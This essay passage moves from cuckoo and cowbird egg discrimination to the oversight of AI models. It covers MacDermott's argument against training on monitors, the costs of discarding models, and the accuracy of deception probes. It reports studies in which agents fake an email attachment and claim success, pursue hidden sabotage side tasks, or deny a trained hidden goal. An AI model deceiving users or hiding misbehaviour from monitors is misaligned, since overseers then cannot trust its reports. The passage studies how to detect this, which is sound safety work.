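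The researchers checked this reasoning by simulating populations with the same overall variation but differently shaped distributions. At an intermediate threshold, hosts whose eggs clustered around two values missed fewer foreign eggs than hosts with continuously varying eggs, and raised no more false alarms. The researchers also simulated a simpler rule in which a host accepts every egg of her own type and rejects all others. She then never rejects her own eggs, but with *n* equally common types she misses a foreign egg with probability 1/*n*, which is one in six for zitting cisticolas. Having more types would reduce these misses, but moving the threshold within the gap between types would not.

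In these simulations, hosts could reject many parasite eggs even though those eggs had exactly the same distribution as the hosts' eggs across the whole population. The standard theory treats two identical distributions as impossible to tell apart. Hosts could do better because each needed to know only her own eggs, and the parasites laid at random. If a cuckoo finch could choose a nest that matched her eggs, the categories would give little protection.

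The field evidence covers only four host species, so some other unusual trait of zitting cisticolas could explain their success. Dixit and colleagues consider this unlikely, because sharper discrimination or more uniform clutches should reduce one type of error while increasing the other. It is also unclear how stable the categories are. If parasites mimic only the common egg types, a female that lays intermediate eggs has an advantage, and her descendants could gradually fill the gap between types that protects the population.

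### Near-perfect mimicry that usually fails

Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that lay highly varied eggs, show how much signatures can protect a host even against an excellent mimic. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes their contest with the African cuckoo, which in the study area lays only in drongo nests and matches the full range of drongo eggs. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

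Lund and colleagues swapped eggs between 114 drongo nests to find out how the hosts decide which eggs to reject. They chose similar eggs where they could, and the hosts rejected 76. The best predictor of rejection was the overall difference across several features of the pattern. No single feature would have predicted rejection as well, because the feature that distinguishes two eggs varies from pair to pair. Six hosts removed one of their own eggs, and four of those left the foreign egg in the nest.

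The researchers then simulated pairing real cuckoo eggs with random drongo clutches, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. If every drongo and every cuckoo had laid the average egg of its species, the predicted rate would have been only 35.9%. The difference between these rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because the sample contained 28 cuckoo eggs and the overall difference in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in rejection.

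If drongos reject 93.7% of African cuckoo eggs, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs in a season would have 1.26 accepted on average. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive to produce young, so she would produce an average of one chick every four years. African cuckoos are still fairly common. They may live long enough to offset these losses, or cuckoos from areas with less discriminating hosts may replenish the local population.

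### Parasites that punish rejection

A parasite can also make its host more lenient by reducing the benefit of a correct rejection. Great spotted cuckoos destroy magpie clutches from which their egg has disappeared, and Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that magpies then accept more eggs in later nesting attempts. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested whether cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed from the nests of prothonotary warblers in Illinois. These small songbirds accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers had to remove the eggs. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles that kept out other predators, and the researchers could shut cowbirds out by changing the size of the opening.

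| Treatment | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg, cowbirds had access | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds never had access | 16 | 0% |

Cowbirds were almost certainly responsible for the nest failures, since no nests failed when cowbirds were shut out. Nests from which the researchers removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer warbler young than nests where they left it. Cowbirds gained from the destruction because they parasitised 85% of the replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson could check, compared with 36% of other nests in the same period. The losses at nests that had never held a cowbird egg suggest that cowbirds also destroy clutches simply to create new opportunities to lay.

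Retaliation reduces M, the loss from a miss compared with a correct rejection, so the best threshold becomes more lenient. Suppose a host raises *a* of its own young if it accepts the parasite and *j* if it rejects and escapes punishment. Ignoring second attempts, rejection is better only if the probability of retaliation is below 1 − *a*/*j*. With three young from accepting and four from unpunished rejection, that limit is 25%. If the parasite's chick would kill the whole brood, *a* is zero and the threat of retaliation gives the host no reason to accept. Davies makes the same point about hosts of cuckoos that evict their nest-mates.

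Retaliation does not seem to be widespread. In *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Nests did better when researchers had removed the cowbird egg (116 nests) than when they had left it (46 nests). This was not a designed experiment, and there was no comparison group of nests from which researchers had removed a junco egg. Juncos also had little to gain by accepting the cowbird egg, since only 5 of the 46 nests where it remained produced any junco young. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be local or limited to a few individual cowbirds.

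The evidence from cuckoos is also mixed. The National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* mentions unsuccessful searches for retaliation by great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan. The Japanese result fits the calculation above, because common cuckoo chicks leave the host with no young of its own, but the Israeli one is harder to explain. In southern Spain, researchers who replaced cuckoo hatchlings in magpie nests saw no retaliation either, according to *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*. Cuckoos may retaliate for the loss of an egg but not of a chick.

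A mathematical model in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* may help to explain why the behaviour is patchy. Retaliation works only if hosts learn from experience and parasites return to the same nests, according to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*. In the model, the frequency of retaliation keeps rising and falling.

### Moving the threshold or separating the cases

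An overseer who is discarding too many honest models can move the threshold or try to make honest models easier to recognise. In the first section's example of 1,000 models, with a base rate of 10% and a detectability of 2, the best threshold discarded 143 honest models and kept 16 deceptive ones. A more lenient threshold could discard only 60 honest models, but it would keep 31 deceptive ones. Raising detectability to 3 would also cut the honest models discarded to 60, while keeping only about 7 deceptive ones.

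The birds' defenses suggest two ways to make deceptive models easier to detect. The first, based on uniform clutches, is for honest models to behave consistently, for example by giving the same answer however a question is phrased. Their scores would then vary less and overlap less with those of deceptive models. The second, based on signatures, is to judge each case against its own record as well as against the average honest model, since the drongo study shows that an average can hide a lot of information.

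Signatures, however, are harder to apply to AI models than consistency is. A signature shows which bird laid an egg, and a host needs to know nothing more. An honest model and a deceptive one may come from the same developer and the same training process, so a mark of origin would appear on both. An overseer needs a feature that depends on honesty and that a deceptive model cannot easily copy. Even then, training models against the check may favour those that pass without being honest, just as rejection by hosts favours better mimicry.

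## Discarding a failed model and training another

Instead of training a model against a check for deception, a developer can apply the check to the finished model and discard the model if it fails. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two ways of using a check lead to very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) restates the argument in a wider discussion of what developers should train on. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

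### Selecting with a test and training on it

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which would produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Misalignment is broader than deception, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each on an idea picked at random. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass the test. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a developer who keeps discarding failures until a model passes has a 50% chance of releasing an aligned model, compared with 10% for releasing the first model regardless of its result.

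Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in small steps that reduce the penalty. In MacDermott's example, every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can therefore avoid the penalty with a small change that hides the problem, without making the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, so passing gives no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a model is aligned stays at about 10%.

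MacDermott compares the methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to receive a million pounds. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works fairly well, but advertising the prize and the sentence in advance does not, because people who speak no French will look up the translation.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, as MacDermott acknowledges. The contrast is also less sharp in practice because developers rarely pick ideas at random. They look at which models failed, change something and try again, so the test gradually influences what they build. If these adjustments raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%, without producing any more aligned ones, a passing model would have a 25% chance of being aligned.

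### How many runs one accepted model takes

MacDermott's example leaves out the cost of the discarded models. The figures below extend the example and are not MacDermott's. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs to get one that does. There is a 55% chance that none of the first three models will pass, and a 14% chance that none of the first ten will.

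A developer who wants more than a 50% chance that the model is aligned could make the threshold stricter or add a second test. The table assumes that the stricter threshold passes 70% of aligned models and 2% of misaligned ones, and that the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Policy | Models that pass | Average runs per accepted model | Chance that the accepted model is aligned | Aligned models discarded per accepted model |
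|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, original threshold | 18% | 5.6 | 50% | 0.06 |
| One test, stricter threshold | 8.8% | 11.4 | 80% | 0.34 |
| Two tests, original threshold | 9% | 11.1 | 90% | 0.21 |

The second test is better than the stricter threshold on every measure. By the standard formula, detectability is about 2.6 in both of the first two rows, so the stricter threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Requiring a model to pass both tests is equivalent to raising detectability to about 3.2. To reach 90% with a single test, the developer would need a threshold so strict that it would take about 17 runs to get an accepted model.

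The advantage depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Suppose that half of the misaligned models that fool the first test also fool the second, instead of a tenth. The chance that a model passing both tests is aligned then falls from 90% to 64%. Two tests that both look for suspicious statements in a model's written reasoning would probably miss many of the same models, since a misaligned model that writes nothing suspicious would pass both.

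False alarms account for very little of the expense in this example. With one test at the original threshold, only one of every 82 discarded models is aligned. Most of the money is spent on models that the developer is right to discard, so better training ideas would help more than a more lenient threshold. If 30% of the ideas worked instead of 10%, a model that passed the original test would have a 79% chance of being aligned, and finding one would take an average of 2.9 runs.

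### What a false alarm costs a developer

A developer who discards an aligned model by mistake must pay for another training run and release its next model later. The price of the run is easier to estimate than the effect of the delay. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026 it was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover hardware and energy but not research staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs in an earlier Epoch AI analysis. In that analysis, Epoch AI also projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

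Many models cost less to train than the record. Anthropic said that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Newer models also do not always require more compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

A final training run costs much less than developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of such spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A developer that discards a finished model still has the data and the experimental results, so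 the loss from a false alarm is smaller than the full development budget.

More recent accounts from Anthropic allow a rough check. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of this went to serving customers. If research and development took $5 billion to $6 billion, and final training runs took 10% to 23% of that, those runs cost between $500 million and $1.4 billion in total. A single run for a leading model might then cost around $500 million. That figure will soon be out of date, because Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

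Delay is harder to price than the training run and may be more expensive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considers its 45% growth over three months disappointing and thinks its models had temporarily lost ground to competitors'. If a three-month delay lost Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue, that would be about $1.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, of which less than $3 billion went to serving customers, so Anthropic would save little by serving fewer of them. A delay might therefore reduce profit by about $1.5 billion. The one-tenth is a guess, and the loss could be much larger if customers left for good.

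The developer may not have to start from the beginning. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In later training, developers shape how it behaves, for example by rewarding good answers and successful work on tasks. A developer that keeps a copy of the pretrained model can return to it and repeat only the later stage.

Developers seem to reuse pretrained models often. Denain and Wu think models sold privately to customers are probably either no larger than the public ones or the same base with a little extra training. One commentator guesses, in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, that Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.8 on the pretrained model behind Opus 4.0.

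The saving from repeating only later training depends on its share of the budget, which developers seldom disclose. Repeating it would cost $250 million if it took half of a $500 million budget, or $50 million if it took a tenth. The delay should also be shorter than if all the training were repeated.

But repeating the later stage helps only if the problem began there. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, estimated in early 2024 that the chance of catastrophic misalignment was 5% to 10% from larger-scale pretraining alone, 10% to 15% from later training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20% to 25% from training on long tasks that reward gaining power or resources. Two years later, Hubinger thought the risk from pretraining had fallen while the other two had changed little. If that is right, a developer could often keep the pretrained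 model. These are one researcher's judgements, though, and an overseer would need evidence about the particular failure.

### Applying the break-even formula

Suppose that discarding a model costs $2 billion, made up of $500 million for another run and $1.5 billion for the delay, and that releasing a misaligned model would do $20 billion of harm. The harm figure is invented, because nobody has a reliable estimate. The loss from a false alarm is $2 billion. The loss from a miss is $18 billion, because the developer would have had to spend $2 billion on a replacement anyway. The break-even probability is therefore

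2 / (2 + 18) = 10%.

The developer should discard the model if the probability that it is misaligned exceeds 10%. The break-even probability would be 1% if the harm were $200 billion and 50% if the harm were $4 billion.

Applied to MacDermott's example, a limit of 10% would reject every model, including those that pass the test, since half of those are misaligned. The reason is that the calculation assumes an aligned replacement. Let H be the harm from a misaligned model, C the cost of obtaining a replacement, and *r* the probability that the replacement is misaligned. Keeping a model that is misaligned with probability *p* has an expected cost of pH, while replacing it has an expected cost of C + rH. The two are equal when

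**p = r + C/H.**

If the costs stay the same and the replacement has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 20%. If the replacement has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the break-even probability rises to 60%. Like that of Reeve's searcher, the developer's best threshold depends on the value of continuing to search.

C also grows with the number of runs that a replacement takes. This comparison of the policies in the table assumes that every run costs the same and that the developer must eventually release a model. Accepting the first model takes one run and leaves a 90% chance of misalignment. Using one test takes 4.6 more runs on average and lowers that chance to 50%. The test is worth using only if the harm from a misaligned model is more than about 11 times the cost of a run, and a second test is worth adding if the harm is more than about 14 times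 that cost. The stricter threshold is never the best choice, because using two tests is cheaper and safer.

At $2 billion a run, those limits are about $23 billion and $28 billion. A developer facing $20 billion of harm would therefore do best to release its first model untested, even though it is probably misaligned. This absurd result comes from assuming that the developer must release something. A 50% chance of $20 billion in harm is an expected loss of $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 brought in about $6 billion and cost about $4 billion to run, for a gross profit of around $2 billion. If a new model would earn a similar amount, the developer should release nothing until it has better ideas or better tests. A company that counts only the harm to itself might decide otherwise, because much of the harm could fall on other people.

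Selection is more attractive when each attempt costs less. If the developer could repeat only the later training, at a total cost of $200 million including delay, one test would be worth using whenever the harm exceeded about $2.3 billion. Training several models at once would not reduce the computing bill, but it would shorten the delay, which would be nearly 17 months if 5.6 three-month runs were done one after another.

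### When few ideas work, or all of them fail together

MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little if aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. Suppose 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing the test then raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. More tests could help in principle. If 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass each test, passing seven independent tests would raise the chance of alignment to 56%. But a developer would need about 118 runs to find a model that passed all seven, which would cost $59 billion even if each run cost only $500 million and delay cost nothing.

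Training ideas may also succeed or fail together. The example treats each run as an independent draw with a 10% chance of success, but real runs often share data, basic methods and researchers. If alignment is harder than those researchers think, most of their ideas may fail for the same reason. Runs that repeat only the later training share even more, including any flaw in the pretrained model.

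Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case 20% of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that none of them work. On average, 10% still work. If alignment is fairly easy, 26% of models pass, and 69% of those are aligned. If no idea works, 10% of models still pass, and all of them are misaligned. A developer who keeps training models until one passes will eventually accept one in either case, so the overall chance that it is aligned is half of 69%, or about 35%. The average number of training runs rises from 5.6 to 6.9.

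The developer can do better by taking the failures into account. Each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, so a later pass is less convincing.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance, before that pass, that any of the ideas work | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 3% |

A model that passes after 20 others have failed deserves far less trust than one that passes at the first attempt, even though their test results are the same. A developer could set a limit on failures in advance. If it stopped after three, an accepted model would have a 48% chance of being aligned, but the developer would end up with no model 57% of the time. It could then look for a different kind of idea instead of trying another from the same list. The limit would be hard to keep, because by then the developer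 would have paid for three training runs and would be under more pressure to release something.

### Which tests to use in training

A published reply to MacDermott disputes the conclusion that a developer should always keep a good test out of training. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of aligned models that pass divided by the share of misaligned models that pass. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may also produce more aligned models, which would raise the odds of alignment before the test. If this second effect is larger, a model that passes is more likely to be aligned than it would have been without training on the test.

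For example, suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but weakens the test so much that 50% of misaligned models pass, along with 95% of aligned ones. A passing model then has a 56% chance of being aligned, slightly better than MacDermott's 50%, and the developer needs only 1.5 runs on average to get one, instead of 5.6. If the same training raised the share of aligned models only to 20%, the chance would be 32%, and the developer would have done better to keep the test out of training. MacDermott rules out the favourable case by assuming that training on the test produces no extra aligned models.

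The reply suggests that the favourable case is more likely early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour and its values have not settled. Testing early can also save money, because the developer can discard a bad model before paying for the rest of its training. A company that can afford only one run may have to release a model that fails the test, so a final test is less useful to it, and it has more reason to improve its chances during training. A company with more money could use a good test on trial runs to learn which ideas fail, instead of drawing repeatedly from the same list.

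*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some of the available tests in training and reserving the others for the finished model. The reserved tests are useful only if they catch misaligned models that the training tests miss. For instance, a developer could train against a fixed probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations to estimate a property such as deception. It could then build a new probe to check the result. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher cited in the same article, is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because that might teach the model to represent its thoughts in a form that no probe can read.

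The article also describes responses to a failed test that fall between penalising the model and discarding it. A developer could fix the flaw in a training task that rewarded cheating. It could also ask another model to describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turn the description into a principle and train the failed model on it. The article's author expects this to produce less hidden misbehaviour than a simple penalty, but is more willing to try it for careless work and cheating on tasks than for scheming. A company that catches a model scheming should probably not release it.

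Others would keep more tests out of training. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the techniques they use to understand how it got there. In an exchange with Nanda that the article reproduces, Bronson Schoen accepts that the question is partly empirical but doubts that companies will wait for the evidence. Schoen expects them to adopt any training method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour. Nanda replies that other researchers could run experiments to check for this, and that if one kind of probe stops working, others may still work. A developer that took Schoen's warning seriously would decide which tests to reserve before training began, since a test that has influenced training cannot provide an independent check on the result.

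## Deception probes: what a low false-alarm limit costs in missed deception

A probe is one test that a developer could reserve for a finished model. In early 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* that its probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Later researchers have lowered that estimate and shown how much deception an overseer may miss by allowing so few false alarms.

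### How a probe produces a flag

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo's method finds the weights. Researchers feed a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive, then fit the weights that best distinguish the two cases. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. The probe therefore has to detect the effect of the instruction, not the truth of the statement.

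To score a new answer, the researchers average the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary chat and finding the score that only 1% of answers exceed. They need deceptive examples only to measure the hit rate.

Small choices in setting the threshold can change the result a lot. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that Apollo's released code had set the threshold at the top 1% of tokens, pooled across answers, instead of the top 1% of answers. When they corrected this, the hit rate fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold caught less deception, so the original must have been flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers.

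Ordinary chat also gives a model little reason to lie, and honest answers in more difficult situations may score higher. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The same probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. An overseer who wants a 1% false-alarm rate in a particular setting has to measure the rate there.

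### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC makes probes easy to compare because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no overseer would use. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the amount of deception a probe misses depends mostly on how high the most suspicious-looking honest cases score.

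*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text monitor, a second model that read a record of an AI agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was. The agents, which are models that act through software tools, were given ordinary computing tasks in a test environment called BashArena, and in some runs were also told to carry out a hidden side task, such as sabotage. With the open model Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the probe and the monitor had nearly equal AUROCs (0.980 and 0.976), but at a 1% false-alarm limit the probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards and the monitor flagged 35%.

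If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, those AUROCs would correspond to hit rates of about 72% and 68%. The probe did as well as expected, but the monitor fell short because it gave very high scores to too many honest steps. It also refused to rate 0.6% of the steps, and the researchers gave each refusal the highest suspicion score. Another monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught no deception at the 1% limit. More than 4% of honest steps either got its top score or went unrated because its provider blocked them, so no threshold could meet the limit.

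### Two results from October 2026

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a broken tool or an order from someone in authority. One agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user that it had sent the label. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's and 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

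The researchers then trained one probe to detect false claims and two others to detect concealment and evasive wording. They tested the probes on 332 runs by Gemini agents. The false-claim probe had an AUROC of 0.979.

| False-alarm limit, per turn | False-claim probe: runs caught | All three probes: runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
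| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

When the false-alarm limit was lowered from 5% to 1%, the probe missed 30 of the 37 runs that contained false claims, catching 18.9%. With so few runs, the percentages are uncertain, and the 95% interval for that detection rate is about 9% to 34%. The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but not anything Gemini had computed without writing it down.

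In this table, hit rates are per run, while the false-alarm limit is per turn. A run counts as a hit if at least one token scores above the threshold. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were spread at random, a probe with a 2% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs of that length. The high AUROC suggests that false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. In either case, dividing 56.8% by 2% does not give a likelihood ratio, because the denominator must be the share of honest runs that the probe flags.

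Hollinsworth and colleagues got more encouraging results with probes trained on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. The probes read six layers of the model, and the larger designs also read many tokens. After each step by the agent, the researchers inserted a question about hidden side tasks and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On BashArena, the same probe design beat every other monitor in the comparison at a 1% false-alarm limit.

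| Agent | Steps caught by the probe | Steps caught by the best monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 76% |

On a second set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probes caught 73%, 46% and 65% of the steps for the same three agents. GPT-6.1 Sol outperformed the probes on Kimi K3 by less than one percentage point.

These figures may overstate how well the probes work. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure performance. The best design also varied. The one that did best on BashArena caught only 29% of Nemotron's steps on SHADE-Arena, while a simpler design caught 46%. The agents were told to pursue the side task, and instructed deception may leave clearer traces than deception a model adopts on its own. On BashArena, the question named what the overseer was looking for, because vaguer questions caused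 more false alarms in long runs.

On the other hand, an overseer doesn't have to catch every step. The researchers counted all steps after the side task began as positive cases, including harmless ones, so a probe could miss many of them and still catch the run. But false alarms also add up over a run. BashArena runs averaged 66 steps, so at a 1% limit, three honest runs of that length would produce about two false flags.

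### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested linear probes on ten sets of examples using Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

The researchers then wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing how the probes scored on the set. When they chose the best probe using only half of a set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The probes do seem to specialise, but an overseer who must guess what kind of deception to expect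 would gain less than the 0.797 average suggests.

Running all the probes at once raises the false-alarm rate. If sixteen probes made independent errors and each flagged 1% of honest answers, together they would flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag no more than about 0.06%. The real penalty should be smaller, because many of Natarajan and colleagues' probes responded to the same answers. Still, the effect appears in the AgentDecept table, where the false-claim probe alone caught 21 of 37 runs at the 2% limit, while all three probes together caught 14 of 39.

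A larger probe with more varied training may reduce this trade-off. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single probes on 28 families of examples, and the probes' accuracy was still improving at about 153,000 transcripts. Natarajan and colleagues studied only linear probes in conversations, so their results don't rule out a broader detector.

### What a single flag means

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false flags when deception is rare. Let *p* be the share of answers that are deceptive, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged answer is deceptive is

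**hp / [hp + f(1 − p)].**

| Share of answers that are deceptive | 95% hits, 1% false alarms | 73% hits, 1% false alarms | 50% hits, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 98% |
| 1% | 49% | 42% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

Apollo's corrected hit rate hardly changes how much an overseer should trust a flag. The false-alarm rate matters much more. If a probe catches only half of the deceptive answers but raises a tenth as many false alarms, its flags are far more reliable, though it misses the other half of the deception.

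Whether missing that much deception is acceptable depends on what the overseer does with a flag. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, about one flag in eleven or twelve from the 95% probe will be correct. That rate is high enough for choosing which transcripts to read but far too low to justify discarding a model.

The best false-alarm limit depends on how common deception is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Assuming bell-shaped scores with an AUROC of 0.98, the rule for the best threshold gives a limit of 1% when 1% of answers are deceptive and a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm only wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, a miss could easily be a hundred times as bad. The best limit would then be about 7%, and the probe would catch 93% of deceptive answers, compared with 72% at the 1% limit.

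### From flagged answers to a verdict on a model

If a probe flags 1% of an honest model's answers, it will raise about ten flags per thousand answers, so a rule that rejected any model with a flag would reject almost every honest model. The overseer has to check whether a model gets more flags than an honest model would on the same questions.

Suppose the overseer collects 1,000 answers and suspects the model if the probe flags 20 or more. The table is based on a 73% hit rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors.

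| Share of the model's answers that are deceptive | Expected flags | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 14 | 6% |
| 1% | 17 | 28% |
| 2% | 24 | 84% |
| 5% | 46 | more than 99% |

Counting flags is a strong test for a model that deceives often, even though the probe is a weak test of any single answer. It does little to detect a model that lies rarely, even if those few lies are the ones that matter. Increasing the number of answers to 10,000, with a cut-off of 129 flags, would raise the chance of catching a model that deceives in 0.5% of its answers from 6% to about 74%. The chance of suspecting an honest model would still be about 0.3%.

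Collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance, but it helps only if the baseline is right. Suppose honest models trigger the probe on 1.4% of the test questions instead of 1%. The rule for 1,000 answers would then flag about 8% of honest models, and the rule for 10,000 would flag about 84%. False alarms may also cluster, for instance if many questions ask for fiction. The overseer should therefore measure the baseline on the same questions, using several models that other evidence suggests are honest, and read the flagged answers before acting on the count.

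The questions also have to elicit the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials to free-tier users, for whom the model had no such goal, so an overseer who tested it only as a free user would have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal when it talks to free-tier users.

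### Measuring errors without reliable examples

These calculations treat the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as known, but both are uncertain for strategic deception because, as Smith and colleagues describe, there are too few reliably labelled examples. Role-play makes labelling harder. In one widely used test, the model guards secret documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

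Instructions can also change what a model seems to believe. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they struggled to get Gemini to drop the claim, so a researcher who labelled the claim a lie might be wrong. Honest labels can also be wrong, because researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning to find deception will label as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down.

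Labelling errors can make a probe look worse or better than it is. If a fifth of the "deceptive" examples are really role-play, a probe that catches 95% of real lies and almost never flags role-play will appear to catch only 76%. But a probe that responds to role-play could do well on the same kind of test and still miss a model that is really lying. Smith and colleagues argue that an overseer needs evidence that a detector works before relying on it for a costly step such as pausing a deployment. They do not claim that existing probes will fail on strategic deception.

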